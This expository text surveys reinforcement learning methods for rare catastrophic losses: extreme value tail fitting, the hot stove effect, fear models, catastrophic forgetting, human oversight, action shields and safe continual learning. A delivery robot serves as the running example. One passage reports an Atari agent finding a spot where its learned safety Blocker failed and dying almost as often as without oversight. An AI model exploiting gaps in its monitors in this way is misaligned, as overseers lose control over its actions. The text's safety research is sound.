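CVaR is hard to estimate because it uses so few outcomes. After 1,000 trips, the worst 1 percent are only ten. Extreme value theory, a branch of statistics used in finance and meteorology, makes use of moderately bad outcomes as well. Its central result is that for a wide range of distributions, losses above a high enough threshold u follow approximately the same kind of curve, the generalized Pareto distribution:

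P(loss > u + y, given loss > u) ≈ (1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ)

Here σ sets the scale of the excess losses, and ξ sets how slowly the probability of a loss falls as its size grows. An analyst can estimate both from moderate losses, then calculate the probability of a loss larger than any in the data.

Suppose rough ground damages the robot a little on many trips, and 50 trips in 1,000 caused a loss above 10. With σ = 10, the formula predicts a loss above 510 on about one trip in 14,000 if ξ = 0.5, but one in 660,000 if ξ = 0.25. Fifty losses are too few to distinguish reliably between these values of ξ, so the extrapolated risk could easily be wrong by a factor of 50.

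In *Extreme Risk Mitigation in Reinforcement Learning using Extreme Value Theory*, NS, Wang and colleagues (2023) applied this approach to agents that learn the whole distribution of future rewards instead of only its average. Their agent replaced the worst 4 percent of that distribution with a fitted Pareto curve and chose actions by the average of the worst 5 percent. They tested it on simulated robots that had a 5 percent chance of incurring a penalty of 30 or 50 at each step they spent moving too fast or leaning too far. The table shows the share of steps that trained agents spent in these penalised states.

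| Simulated robot | Three methods without the fitted tail | With the fitted tail |
|---|---|---|
| Running on two legs | 17–41% | 2.9% |
| Hopping on one leg | 11–56% | 3.7% |
| Walking on two legs | 15–20% | 3.0% |

The hopping and walking robots earned less reward with this method than with any other. When the experimenters lowered the chance of a penalty from 10 to 3 percent, the running robot's share of risky steps rose from 1.1 to 6.4 percent. Even 3 percent is not very rare, since a robot that spent all 1,000 steps of an episode in a risky state would incur about 30 penalties. NS and colleagues wrote that the fitted curve can extrapolate to unseen values, but they did not test it on a penalty that had never occurred in training.

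*Extreme Value Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Gao, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) later applied the theory to limits on cost. The method fitted a Pareto curve to the runs with the highest costs, used it to set a safety margin, and required the expected cost plus this margin to stay within the limit. The agent also replayed extreme experiences more often. In simulated navigation tasks, its average cost soon fell below the limit of 25 and stayed there. The method worked with as few as 10 samples for the fit in one task but needed more than 20 in another. Gao and colleagues note that the curve may fit badly when extreme costs differ only slightly from ordinary ones.

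The 2024 paper *Catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning with extreme-value-theory-based policy gradients* used the fitted tail to estimate CVaR directly, but its method worked only for policies with few adjustable numbers. Pérez Mendoza and Godin (2026), in *Deep catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning*, extended the method to neural networks. They trained a program to trade a share to offset the losses from an option it had sold, in a simulated market where the price occasionally jumps. The goal was to minimise the average of the worst 0.1 percent of losses.

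With 50,000 simulated price histories, only 50 fall in the worst 0.1 percent. The new method fits its curve to 500 to 10,000 histories (1 to 20 percent). A lower threshold gives more data but a worse fit, so the program tests several thresholds and uses the plain average of the worst losses if the curve fits at none of them.

On ordinary price histories, programs trained with and without the fitted tail had the same average result. On 3,000 histories from the most extreme 0.1 percent, the fitted tail reduced the average loss from 17.5 to 10.0 and the largest loss from 114 to 84. It helped at every training size from 50,000 to 400,000 histories. But about 2.5 percent of all histories contained a jump, the event that caused the extreme losses, so even the smallest training set had over 1,000 examples of it.

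### When there is nothing to extrapolate from

All of these methods need moderate losses that have the same cause as the extreme ones. If rough ground often scuffed the robot's wheels, sometimes cracked one and very rarely broke an axle, the scuffs and cracks would be evidence about the risk to the axle. The designer would have to record the damage as a number, because the robot cannot fit a curve to scuffs that don't affect its reward.

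A trip on the short route either earns 2 or, if the fault occurs, loses 4,998, so before the first fault there are no losses to fit.

The records may also contain moderate losses with a different cause, such as the robot sometimes having to wait for a lift. A program can fit a Pareto curve to the longest delays, and the curve may pass every statistical test. It would put the chance of losing 5,000 close to zero, which would be a sound estimate for lift delays but would contain no information about the fault.

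## Checking whether one punishment taught too much

After a fault, the delivery robot has a reason to avoid the short route. But if it switches to the safe route for good, it collects no more evidence about the short one. Switching is the right decision if faults happen once in 1,000 trips, but if they happen once in 100,000, the robot loses 0.95 on every later trip, and nothing that happens on the safe route will correct the mistake.

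This is the hot stove effect. Fujikawa (2009), in *On the relative importance of the hot stove effect*, traces the name to Mark Twain's remark that a cat that has jumped on a hot stove will never do it again, but won't jump on a cold one either. A learner that underestimates an option stops trying it, so the error lasts, whereas experience corrects an overestimate. *The Hot Stove Effect* (2023), a review chapter, credits Denrell and March with describing this asymmetry in 2001. The same asymmetry favours optimistic initial estimates.

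### Why the timing of a fault matters

Suppose the robot averages the results of all its trips on each route and takes the route with the higher average. If its first fault comes on trip n on the short route, its average for that route becomes 2 − 5,000/n.

| First fault on short trip | Estimate after the fault | Further clean trips needed to get back to 1 | Total trips this takes with ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
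| 10 | −498 | 4,990 | about 100,000 |
| 1,000 | −3 | 4,000 | 80,000 |
| 4,000 | 0.75 | 1,000 | 20,000 |
| 10,000 | 1.5 | none | none |

A robot that has its first fault on trip 10 stops taking the short route, while one that has the same fault on trip 10,000 continues because its estimate is still above the safe route's value of 1. On the original short route, 99.3 percent of robots have their first fault within 5,000 trips, and all of them eventually drop the route. On the variant, about 5 percent have enough early faults to push their average below 1 at some point. If they never explore, they stay on the safe route forever.

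The share of dropped routes that are good depends on how common bad routes are. Suppose there are 1,000 short routes, each with its own robot. If half the routes are bad, the robots drop those 500 and about 25 of the good ones. If only 10 are bad, they drop those 10 and about 50 good ones, so five out of six dropped routes were worth keeping. Nobody can tell from the robots' own records which of these two situations they are in.

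Exploration corrects the error slowly, because with ε = 0.1 only one trip in 20 provides new evidence. On the variant, if a fault occurs on trip 10, the robot therefore loses about 85,000 in reward before it returns, 17 times the punishment for the fault.

The timing of a fault has little effect on how a Q-learner with a fixed learning rate responds. With α = 0.1 and six-step returns, a fault lowers the estimate by about 475 whether it happens on trip 10 or trip 10,000, so even a long record of fault-free trips does not keep the robot on the route. The robot needs 59 fault-free short trips to recover, or about 1,200 trips in all with ε = 0.1. But it recovers just as quickly on the original route, which it should keep avoiding.

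Without exploration, a high learning rate makes the trap worse. *Predator or provider?* models wild animals that learn whether to flee from humans. Animals that gave more weight to recent encounters were more likely to end up avoiding humans if any humans were dangerous. Once an animal had learned to avoid humans completely, it could not learn to stay.

### Denrell's two-period model

*Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* (Denrell, 2024) shows that a learner can end up with a biased estimate of an option just by trying it less often after a bad start, even if it never abandons the option.

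In his model, a learner first draws k results from an option whose results are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. If their average is above a cutoff c, the learner draws h more results, and otherwise it draws l more. It then takes the plain average of everything it has seen. The expected value of this final average is

−σ√k (h − l) / [√(2π) (k + l)(k + h)] × e^(−c²k/(2σ²))

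Suppose the learner starts with two draws, then takes ten more if their average is positive and one more if it is negative. With σ = 1 and c = 0, the expected final average is −0.141, and 58.7 percent of learners end up with a negative average, although the true mean is 0.

The bias arises because good and bad starts are equally likely, but later draws dilute a good start more. If the first two draws average +1, the ten new draws reduce the expected final average to 2/12, or about 0.17. If the first two average −1, a single new draw only raises the expected final average to −2/3.

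More variable results make the bias larger: with σ = 5, the expected final average is −0.705. Denrell also proved that the average is too low for any distribution of results, as long as a better start always leads to more draws. The same holds for learners that give recent results more weight. If a better start leads to fewer draws, the final average is too high. The bias disappears if the learner fixes the number of draws in advance, and shrinks as the number of draws grows.

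His result that most learners' estimates end up too low requires a symmetric distribution, and the robot's distribution is extremely skewed. On the variant, about 95 percent of the averaging robots keep the short route, and about 5 percent drop it with an estimate that is far too low. That 5 percent makes the average estimate across robots too low, even though most robots are not too pessimistic.

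### Why Bayesian learners are right on average but mostly too low

A Bayesian learner takes the size of its sample into account, so it might avoid the problem. Denrell tested this with options whose true means are drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The learner uses this distribution as its prior.

The final belief averaged over all learners is exactly 0, which is correct. A Bayesian belief already reflects everything the learner can expect to find out, so the expected change from further draws is zero, even when the learner chooses how many to take.

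Even so, most learners end up with a belief below 0. Under the same rule of two draws followed by ten more or one more, the share is 53.4 percent when the variance of the results is 1 and 57.7 percent when it is 5. Learners with a bad start stop after three draws, so their beliefs tend to be only mildly negative and held with little confidence. Learners with a good start take twelve draws, which can support a strongly positive belief. The many mildly negative beliefs are balanced by fewer, strongly positive ones.

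*Adaptive behavior can produce maladaptive anxiety due to individual differences in experience* (Meacham and Bergstrom, 2016) shows that even the best possible learning rule leaves some learners stuck being too cautious. In its model, a fox finds a series of burrows. If the fox digs up a burrow, it gains 1 for a rabbit and loses 1 for a badger. If it walks away, it gets nothing. A quarter of the burrows contain badgers in a good environment and three quarters in a bad one. The fox starts by thinking the two environments are equally likely.

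Meacham and Bergstrom calculated the strategy with the highest expected payoff, including the value of what the fox learns by digging. After 20 burrows, 11.1 percent of the foxes in the good environment wrongly believed they were probably in the bad one. Only 0.2 percent of the foxes in the bad environment made the opposite mistake. Most of the wrongly pessimistic foxes had dug a few times, met badgers and given up.

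A more optimistic rule would help some of these foxes, but it would get less reward on average because foxes in the bad environment would meet more badgers. So if a trained agent wrongly avoids something, that doesn't prove that its learning algorithm is bad.

### Risk aversion that nobody programmed

The same asymmetry can make an ordinary algorithm act as if it disliked risk. *Algorithmic Risk Aversion and Recommendation-Mediated Demand* (Haupt and Narayanan, 2026) studies ε-greedy agents that average past rewards and gradually stop exploring. Suppose one option always gives 0 and another gives a random reward that averages 0 and is equally likely to be positive or negative. An agent that cares only about average reward should have no preference. But the paper proves that the probability of choosing the certain option approaches 1.

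When the risky option's average is above 0, the agent chooses the option nearly every time, and the average soon changes. When the average is below 0, the agent tries the option only while exploring, so the average stays below 0 for a long time. The agent spends more and more of its time with the average below 0.

The proof requires the certain option to be at least as good as any other and the random rewards to be symmetric. In simulations, the preference for certainty also appeared with skewed rewards. This preference could also cause temporary mistakes when the risky option was better. After 1,000 steps, the agent still chose the certain option more than half the time.

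Haupt and Narayanan tested two corrections. The first divides each reward by the square root of the agent's probability of choosing that option, so rewards from options it rarely chooses count for more. This removed the preference between two options, provided the agent explored enough, but failed in a simulation with three. The second divides by the probability itself, which gives an unbiased estimate, but it overcorrected and made the agent prefer risk.

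The second correction adds a bonus of ρ√(ln t / N) to each option's average, where t is the number of steps so far, N is the number of times the agent has chosen that option, and ρ sets the size of the bonus. It works for any number of equally good options if ρ is large enough. In the simulations, ρ = 2 was large enough but ρ = 0.02 was not.

A bonus of that size would not help the robot. After a fault on trip 10, the robot's estimate for the short route is 499 below its estimate for the safe route, and with ρ = 2 the bonus is still only about 2.4 after a million steps. Raising ρ to 5,000, to match the punishment, would send the robot back immediately. But on the original route, the robot would make millions of short trips, with thousands of faults, before the bonus fell below the gap of 4 between the routes.

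### Evidence from people and rats

In people, the hot stove effect competes with the tendency to underweight rare events. Fujikawa had 42 students at Kyoto Sangyo University make 400 choices in each of three problems, seeing only the result of the option they chose. In the first problem, one button always paid 3 points, while the other, risky button paid 4 points 80 percent of the time and otherwise nothing, for an average of 3.2. Relying on small samples makes the risky button more attractive, because most small samples contain few zeros or none. But under the hot stove effect, a student who gets a zero early may give up on the risky button and switch to the certain one.

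The students chose the risky button 48 percent of the time, compared with 63 percent in an earlier experiment by Barron and Erev with the same problem. Fujikawa concluded that the hot stove effect is about as important as reliance on small samples. In another problem, both tendencies discourage choosing a button that pays 32 points 10 percent of the time and otherwise nothing. Students chose it 22 percent of the time, compared with 28 percent in the earlier experiment.

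The individual results in the first problem reveal more than the average. Three students pressed the risky button only once in 400 choices, which is what the hot stove effect predicts if that press paid nothing. But two students never pressed it, so a bad result can't explain their choices. The comparison with Barron and Erev also involves different groups of people, which may explain part of the gap.

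Rich and Gureckis (2015), in *The Attentional Learning Trap and How to Avoid It*, found a related problem in a task with no randomness. They asked 101 people to play a beekeeper who sees one bee from each hive and decides whether to collect honey. The bees differed in four features, such as stripes and number of wings, and only bees with one particular combination of two of these features were dangerous. Collecting from a friendly hive earned 2 cents, and collecting from a dangerous one cost 10 cents. Some participants learned about a hive only if they tried to collect from it, while others also learned about the hives they avoided.

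In a later test without feedback, participants who had learned only from their own attempts chose correctly 71.5 percent of the time, compared with 81.5 percent for the others. Those who had learned only from their own attempts more often followed a rule based on a single feature, such as avoiding every striped bee, and so avoided many friendly hives. They also estimated that 35.8 percent of hives were dangerous, while the other group estimated 28.2 percent, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The true figure was 25 percent. The two groups' total scores did not differ significantly.

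In a computer model of the same task, the trap disappeared when the learner received the same amount of feedback on randomly chosen hives. So the trap was caused by which hives the learner got feedback on, rather than how much feedback it got. A robot could make the same mistake by avoiding all rough ground after a fault that happens only on wet, rough ground.

In *The limits of learning*, Rich and Gureckis (2018) define a learning trap as a false belief that persists even after extensive experience. People in their experiments kept falling into the trap despite several changes designed to prevent it. The simpler version, in which one bad result puts someone off a single uncertain option, has been surprisingly hard to produce in the laboratory, as Rich and Gureckis acknowledge in their 2015 paper. According to *Children are more exploratory and learn more than adults*, young children explored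 more than adults in a task with a learning trap and learned its true structure better.

Rats can learn to avoid a rare and severe punishment without giving up on a task. In one experiment, 20 rats chose among four holes that delivered either sugar pellets or a time-out during which the rats could earn nothing. Two of the holes caused a 240-second time-out on fewer than 1 percent of choices. The other two never did, but their ordinary time-outs averaged 9.3 seconds instead of 8.7. Thirteen rats avoided the long time-out almost completely, even though this meant slightly longer ordinary waits. Some of them also often chose a hole that usually gave smaller rewards but on rare occasions gave 80 pellets.

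This may not have been an overreaction, because about one long time-out in every 370 time-outs is enough to make the safer holes better. The result is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the experimenters had assigned each rat's two favourite holes to the options without the extreme punishment, and every rat had experienced that punishment several times in training. All the rats kept working through 41 sessions, which counts against a strong hot stove effect in this task.

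### A separate system for fear

The best-fitting models for most of these rats gave extreme events their own weight, separate from the average of ordinary results. *Balancing safety and efficiency in human decision-making* (Mahajan, Tong and colleagues, 2024) explored what an agent gains from a separate memory for punishment. Its agent has an ordinary reinforcement learner and a fear system that learns only about punishments and pushes the agent to withdraw. A weight ω between 0 and 1 sets how much fear influences each choice. The intrinsic fear algorithm for neural networks also learns about danger separately.

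In a simulated grid with painful cells on the way to a goal, raising ω from 0.1 to 0.5 reduced the total pain but increased the number of steps the agent needed. At 0.9, the agent did badly on both measures because it avoided pain so strongly that it had trouble finding the goal. Another simulation offered a reward of 0.1 on one side and a reward of 1 on the other. Reaching the larger reward meant crossing cells that carried a penalty of at least 0.5. Without fear, the agent went to each side about equally often. With more fear, it chose the small reward more often and did not learn the value of the path to the large one.

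Mahajan and colleagues then let ω vary with uncertainty, which they measured as a running average of the size of recent temporal-difference errors. Fear influenced the agent strongly at first and less as its predictions improved, with ω settling at 0.42. This agent was almost as safe as the one with ω fixed at 0.5 and reached the goal in fewer steps.

They also tested the idea on 28 people in virtual reality, who had to touch a jellyfish or pull back to avoid a mild electric shock. For some jellyfish, the choice made no difference in the first half of the experiment but did in the second. A model with variable fear fitted the choices and reaction times better than one with fixed fear. However, simpler measures of behaviour showed no significant effect, and the experiment tested only a decrease in uncertainty.

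This measure of uncertainty rises and falls at the wrong times for a rare hazard. After hundreds of clean trips, the robot's prediction errors are close to zero, so fear has almost no influence when the first fault occurs. The fault produces a very large error, but a running average of recent errors falls again during the uneventful trips that follow on the safe route. The robot would become less fearful without having learned anything new about the short route.

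### Retrying what the agent has dropped

The most direct test is to make the agent try the option again. Meacham and Bergstrom say their model predicts the success of exposure therapy, in which anxious people face situations they wrongly consider dangerous. *Computation in Psychotherapy, or How Computational Psychiatry Can Aid Learning-Based Psychological Therapies* describes how a therapist can do this gradually, starting with situations that only resemble the feared one.

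The robot's owner can calculate whether a retrial is worth the risk. Suppose the owner knows that the route is either the original or the variant, and orders the robot to take it until it has a second fault or 5,000 clean trips. On the original, this retrial lasts 993 trips on average and earns about 4,000 less reward than staying on the safe route. On the variant, the robot passes about 95 percent of the time and regains a route that earns 0.95 more per trip than the safe one.

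A fault on trip 10 is about 99 times as likely on the original as on the variant. If the two kinds of route are equally common, this route has only a 1 percent chance of being good, so a retrial is worthwhile only if the robot has more than about 435,000 trips left. If 99 routes in 100 are good, the chance rises to 50 percent, and 5,000 remaining trips are enough to make the retrial worthwhile.

This calculation applies only if the harm is bounded. If a second fault could injure someone, the owner should move the retrial to a simulator or a closed track, or skip it. Even for an ordinary fault, running the retrial without parcels would make it cheaper, but also less informative if heavy loads contribute to faults.

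### Learning from other agents

A robot can also learn about the short route from robots that still use it, but the timing of the decision matters here too. Suppose 100 robots on the variant share one running average and all leave the route as soon as it falls below 1. The chance of wrongly leaving is still about 5 percent, the same as for a single robot, but the whole fleet leaves together.

If each robot first makes 200 trips regardless of the results, the fleet has 20,000 trips before anyone decides. It would then take at least four faults to bring the average down to 1, and the chance of that on the variant is below 1 in 10,000. This works because, as Denrell explains, the sample size no longer depends on early results. The drawback is that if the route turns out to be the original, the average loss compared with the safe route is 80,000.

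People don't make full use of what others know. In *How does social learning affect stable false beliefs?*, Budiono, Hartley and Gureckis found that watching another person's choices, without seeing the results, helped people escape a learning trap in two of three experiments. In *Decision rule inference limits social escape from learning traps* (2025), the same researchers found in five experiments that most trapped learners stayed trapped even after watching a partner use the best rule. Sharing results as well as choices should help a robot more, because it can add the results directly to its own average.

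### Recording how much evidence an estimate has

A value estimate of −498 may come from ten trips or from ten million. If the agent stores only the estimate, neither the agent nor anyone inspecting it can tell which. The trainer should also record how often the agent has tried each action, how many bad results it had, and when it last tried the action. The first candidates to retry are actions the agent avoids because of a single early result.

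The trainer can also test directly whether one experience is responsible by copying the agent, removing that experience from the copy's memory, retraining the copy if necessary, and comparing it with the original. *Is this machine playing?* (2026) describes such a test on AI agents that learn by writing notes in text files. One agent had wrongly noted that placing blocks was unreliable and that it should throw them instead. When the researchers erased every mention of this belief, the agent built significantly taller towers. Different agents had recorded different false beliefs, and some none, so the researchers suggest letting agents share what they have learned.

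If the copy does better, the experience hurt the agent's performance in that test. That alone doesn't justify deleting the memory, because a robot with no record of its fault would earn more reward in almost every short test, on the original route as well as the variant.

### When avoidance is cheap insurance

There is a good argument for leaving some of these mistakes alone. Meacham and Bergstrom describe the smoke detector principle: a well-designed detector gives many false alarms because missing a fire is much worse than a false alarm. *Predator or provider?* makes the similar point that staying near humans can be too dangerous for animals even if only a few of those humans are hunters.

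The size of the punishment also affects whether the robot's avoidance is a mistake. If the penalty were 500,000 instead of 5,000, the variant would be worth −3, and leaving after one fault would be right on both routes. When the possible outcome is a catastrophe, even a large chance that the route is safe may not justify going back to check.

The agent loses more through this precaution as it avoids more things. If the robot drops one route, it loses at most 0.95 per trip on that journey. If it avoids every route with rough ground because of the same fault, it loses a similar amount on journeys where the ground was never dangerous, and it stops collecting the evidence that could distinguish the safe routes from the dangerous ones.

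## Checking that the agent does not forget

A trainer who decides that the delivery robot should stay off the short route has to check that it keeps doing so, because the robot can forget that the route is dangerous. Later trips on that route that go well can overwrite what the robot learned, even if it keeps its estimates in a table. If it uses a neural network, it can also forget while avoiding the short route altogether.

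### How clean trips overwrite a fault

Suppose the estimate for the short route has settled at 2 when the first fault occurs, and the robot's update includes the whole punishment. With α = 0.1 and no discounting, the estimate falls from 2 to −498. After n clean trips it is 2 − 500 × 0.9^n, which first exceeds the safe route's value of 1 on the 59th trip.

On the original short route, the robot has a 94 percent chance of making 59 trips in a row without a fault, so it nearly always goes back to preferring that route before it has another fault. With ε = 0.1, this takes about 1,200 trips in all. The robot then prefers the short route for about 1,050 trips, until the next fault, and the cycle starts again. However long it trains, it has a fault about once in 2,100 trips. If it continued to take the short route only when exploring, it would have a fault once in 20,000 trips.

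| Learning rate | Estimate after the first fault | Clean short trips needed to pass 1 | Chance of another fault before then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −498 | 59 | 6% |
| 0.01 | −48 | 390 | 32% |
| 0.001 | −3 | 1,609 | 80% |

A lower learning rate makes the robot forget more slowly, but it also slows down everything else the robot learns. With α = 0.001, the robot needs 693 clean trips instead of seven to raise a new route's estimate from 0 to above 1.

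Even 1,609 trips is far too few. After one fault in n trips, the Bayesian robot with a uniform prior expects a fault rate of 2/(n + 2), so it would return only after about 10,000 short trips with no second fault. A robot can avoid overwriting by counting its trips and faults on each route, because the count of faults never decreases.

### Why a neural network forgets a danger it avoids

If a robot stored its estimates in a table and stopped exploring, its estimate of −498 for the short route would never change. In a neural network, training on the safe route also changes the estimate for the short one, and once the robot avoids the short route, it collects no new data to keep that estimate low. Catastrophic forgetting affects dangers in this way because the better an agent avoids a danger, the less its training data contain about it.

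Many agents train on a replay buffer, a store of past experience, but this helps them remember a fault only while the buffer contains one. Suppose the buffer holds the robot's last 10,000 trips, of which 5 percent used the short route. There is a 61 percent chance that none of those 500 short trips has a fault. In that case, the network trains on hundreds of short trips worth 2 each and no example of a fault. Keeping every trip doesn't solve the problem, because faults become a smaller and smaller share of what the network trains on.

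*Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues, 2018) demonstrated the problem with a game called Adventure Seeker. The player stands at a position between 0 and 1 on a hill that slopes up to the right. Each turn, the player moves 0.01 to the left or right, plus some random noise, and earns a reward equal to the new height. A player who goes past either end falls off, which ends the episode and counts as a catastrophe. The best policy is simply to move right below a certain position and left above it.

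A deep Q-network quickly learned a good policy, but with further training it began always moving right, and the player fell off the edge again. This probably happened because an agent that avoids the edge collects data only from the slope, where being further right is always better, and its network extends this pattern to the edge. The same kind of agent also kept failing at Cart-Pole, a standard task in which a cart must balance a pole, and its failure rate stayed constant however long it trained.

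### Intrinsic fear

To stop this, Lipton and colleagues trained a second network, the fear model, to predict whether a catastrophe was close. When a catastrophe occurs, the last few states before it go into a danger buffer, and the earlier states of that episode go into a safe buffer. The fear radius is the number of states before a catastrophe that count as dangerous. The fear model trains on equal numbers of states from the two buffers. The danger buffer keeps every state it receives, which is feasible because catastrophes are rare.

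The fear model's output F(s′), a number between 0 and 1, lowers the value towards which the Q-network trains:

r + max Q(s′,a′) − λF(s′)

Here λ, the fear factor, sets the size of the penalty. (The published formula leaves out the discount factor.) The agent increases λ gradually because large values make early training unstable.

The penalty could make the agent too timid, but the reward it loses as a result is limited. Suppose that rewards lie between 0 and 1 and that the best policy spends at most a share ε of its time in danger states. The penalty then lowers that policy's average reward by at most λε per step. The policy that is best under the penalty must score at least as well with the penalty included, and its real reward is no lower than that score. The agent therefore loses at most λε per step compared with the best policy. With λ = 0.5 and ε = 1 percent, that is 0.005. With λ =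 40, the value used in Adventure Seeker, it is 0.4, so the guarantee is useful only if the best policy almost never enters a danger state.

In Adventure Seeker, every agent with a fear model stopped falling within 14 episodes. In Cart-Pole, a short fear radius worked in some runs and failed in others. In the failed runs, the fear model gave a warning only in the last five moves before a fall, when it was too late to recover. A radius of 20 worked much better. Agents that replayed the catastrophes more often, without a fear model, did no better than the ordinary agent.

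The agent with a fear model earned more reward than the ordinary agent in all three Atari games tested. It also lost fewer lives in Asteroids, but in Seaquest it lost lives about as often as the ordinary agent, perhaps because it had found a way to trade lives for points.

The delivery robot's fear radius would have to reach back at least five steps, to the choice of route. Even then, the fear model's output on rough ground would be about one half for both the original short route and the variant, whatever the fault rate. This is because rough ground would make up a similar share of both buffers, and the model trains on equal numbers of examples from each. With a large λ, the robot would avoid both routes. The guarantee does not cover the variant, where the best policy takes the rough ground on every trip.

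### A human who blocks dangerous actions

In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) kept the protection outside the agent. A person watched an agent play an Atari game for about four hours and replaced every catastrophic action with a safe one before it took effect. The agent received a penalty for each attempt. The team then trained a classifier, the Blocker, to imitate the person's decisions, and it replaced the person for the rest of training. They set it to block doubtful actions too, so that it would miss as few catastrophes as possible.

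The team defined a catastrophe as moving the paddle near the bottom of the screen in Pong, shooting one's own barriers in Space Invaders, and dying on the first level of Road Runner. Agents caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game without oversight. Agents with oversight caused none in Pong or Space Invaders and still learned to play well.

For comparison, other agents received the penalty without the blocking. In Pong, the penalty was larger than any reward an agent could win in an episode, so causing a catastrophe was never worthwhile. These agents caused far fewer catastrophes than agents without oversight, but they never stopped causing them entirely.

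To find out why, Saunders and colleagues counted how often a blocked agent still tried to cause a catastrophe after it had mastered Pong. It did so about once every 100,000 frames, or once every 100 episodes. They then switched off learning, the random choice of actions, or both.

| How the agent chose actions | Attempts per 100 episodes, still learning | Attempts per 100 episodes, learning switched off |
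|---|---|---|
| At random, using the network's probabilities | 1.2 | 0.3 |
| Always the most probable action | 7.9 | 0 |

Removing the randomness from the agent's choices increased the attempts while the agent was learning, which suggests that random choices did not cause them. The attempts fell only when learning stopped. The probability that the network assigned to a catastrophic action also kept changing, ranging from one in a billion to 30 percent. These results fit catastrophic forgetting well, although the test cannot rule out some other instability in training.

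In Road Runner, agents can learn that dying at the right moment lets them repeat part of the first level, where they score more than on the second. An early Blocker prevented this for 16 million frames. The agent then found a spot in the top right corner where the Blocker failed to detect the danger, and the agent's death rate rose almost to the level without oversight. After the team spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in the training labels, a retrained Blocker reduced deaths to one per 10,000 frames, compared with one per 200 without oversight.

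The cost in human time depends on how rare the danger is. In Pong, the person needed 0.8 seconds per observation, one observation in 166 was catastrophic, and the Blocker needed 120 catastrophic examples:

0.8 × 166 × 120 ≈ 16,000 seconds, or 4.4 hours

If only one observation in 100,000 had been catastrophic, the same lesson would have taken about 110 days. The delivery robot would need 120,000 trips on the short route to encounter 120 faults. All the catastrophes in these games could also be avoided at the last moment, whereas the robot's supervisor would have to intervene at the fork, before anything looked wrong.

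### Forbidden actions and fixed instincts

An agent can also keep a list of its mistakes. In *Learning a Shield from Catastrophic Action Effects*, Shperberg, Liu and Stone (2022) gave agents a table of actions that had proved catastrophic and the states in which they had done so. The agent can never repeat a listed action in the same state, however its network changes. Other agents in the same environment can use the same table, even if they have different goals.

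In the experiments, agents moved through a grid that contained no lava in about 94 percent of episodes. They received a reward of 10 for reaching the goal and a penalty of 1,000 for stepping into lava. Only the agent with the table reliably found the best policy. Every other method repeated a mistake within 200 episodes, and some learned to avoid lava by hardly moving. Ten agents with a shared table found the best policy about ten times faster than ten with separate tables.

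The table cannot generalise to similar states. Each entry forbids one action in one exact state, so the table is useless where exact states never recur. A neural network trained on the same mistakes could cover similar states, but it might block safe actions and allow known mistakes again. Shperberg and colleagues suggest combining the two. They also suggest saving memory by deleting entries that the agent has not needed recently, but those entries record the dangers that the agent's network is most likely to have forgotten.

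The method assumes that someone tells the agent which action was to blame. If an engineer traces the robot's first fault to the fork, a single entry will keep the robot off the short route for good. This is the right outcome for a catastrophe and for the original route, but on the variant it makes the hot stove effect permanent.

Another way to protect a lesson is to store it in weights that the agent cannot change. Grbic and Risi (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning through Meta-learned Instincts*, used simulated evolution to develop two networks together. The policy network learns during the agent's lifetime. The instinct network changes only between generations, and it can replace part of the policy's action with its own:

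final action = s × policy's action + (1 − s) × instinct's action

The instinct network sets s, a number between 0 and 1, separately for each direction of movement.

The agents had to find one of four goals on a plane with four hazardous areas. In about 4,000 steps of learning, agents with evolved instincts entered a hazardous area 0.05 times on average, compared with 75.9 for agents that started from random weights. But agents with an evolved policy and no instinct network entered one 0.03 times, so the instincts were not necessary for safety. The instincts mainly helped the agents get much closer to their goals.

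Instincts generalise to new goals as long as the hazards stay the same. The experiment was a limited test of this, because evolution had used the same four goals. The method also did not reduce the number of accidents needed to learn about the hazards, since each generation took almost four million steps in the simulator. Evolution could give the delivery robot an instinct against the short route only if the simulator already contained the fault.

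### Recent results in control tasks

These experiments, published between 2016 and 2022, used simple tasks and older agents. More recent work tests whether an agent keeps to a safety limit when its task or body changes. *On the Design of Safe Continual RL Methods* (Coursey, Quinones-Grueiro and Biswas, 2025) found that a method built for safety kept violations low but forgot how to do earlier tasks, while a method built to prevent forgetting retained the tasks better but did not take the safety limit into account.

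*Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments* (Coursey, Diaz-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2026) extended this to eight methods and three simulated robots. A "cheetah" and an "ant" had to run as far as possible without exceeding a speed limit, and every million steps they lost legs or regained them. The third robot, an arm, switched between closing a faucet, pushing a button and closing a drawer, and had to avoid tipping over a coffee mug in every task. The robots returned to earlier tasks so that the experimenters could measure how much the robots had forgotten.

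One method for preventing forgetting, elastic weight consolidation (EWC), estimates how important each weight θᵢ was for an earlier task. It then adds a penalty for changing that weight:

(λ/2) Fᵢ (θᵢ − θᵢ\*)²

Here Fᵢ is the estimated importance, θᵢ\* is the weight's value at the end of the earlier task, and λ sets how strongly the weights are protected. A variant called Safe EWC also subtracts five times the safety cost from the reward.

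The table compares a standard learner (PPO), a learner with a limit on its cost (CPO), and the two versions of EWC. Forgetting is the share of the agent's improvement on a task that it has lost by the time it returns to that task.

| Method | Cheetah: reward | Cheetah: forgetting | Cheetah: safety cost | Arm: success | Arm: forgetting | Arm: safety cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 2,079 | 0.24 | 7,368 | 89% | 0.44 | 112,210 |
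| CPO | 1,536 | 0.59 | 496 | 85% | 0.56 | 68,818 |
| PPO with EWC | 2,037 | 0.24 | 6,423 | 88% | 0.37 | 130,253 |
| Safe EWC | 1,631 | 0.18 | 393 | 14% | 0.07 | 25,014 |

Safe EWC did well with the cheetah. With the arm, it was safer mostly because the agent seldom completed its task, and the agent had learned too little to forget much. The arm's safety costs also varied enormously between runs. Another variant of EWC gave less protection to weights that had produced unsafe behaviour, to help the agent unlearn it, but violations hardly fell.

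Violations increased for every method just after a change of task, although the safety limit stayed the same. Some of the increase may come from the new conditions rather than forgetting, since a robot that has just lost a leg cannot control its speed as before. But CPO's violations with the arm jumped when it first switched to the button task, and again when it returned to that task. Coursey and colleagues interpret this as forgetting, and recommend that future methods store safety lessons explicitly, for example by rehearsing dangerous situations.

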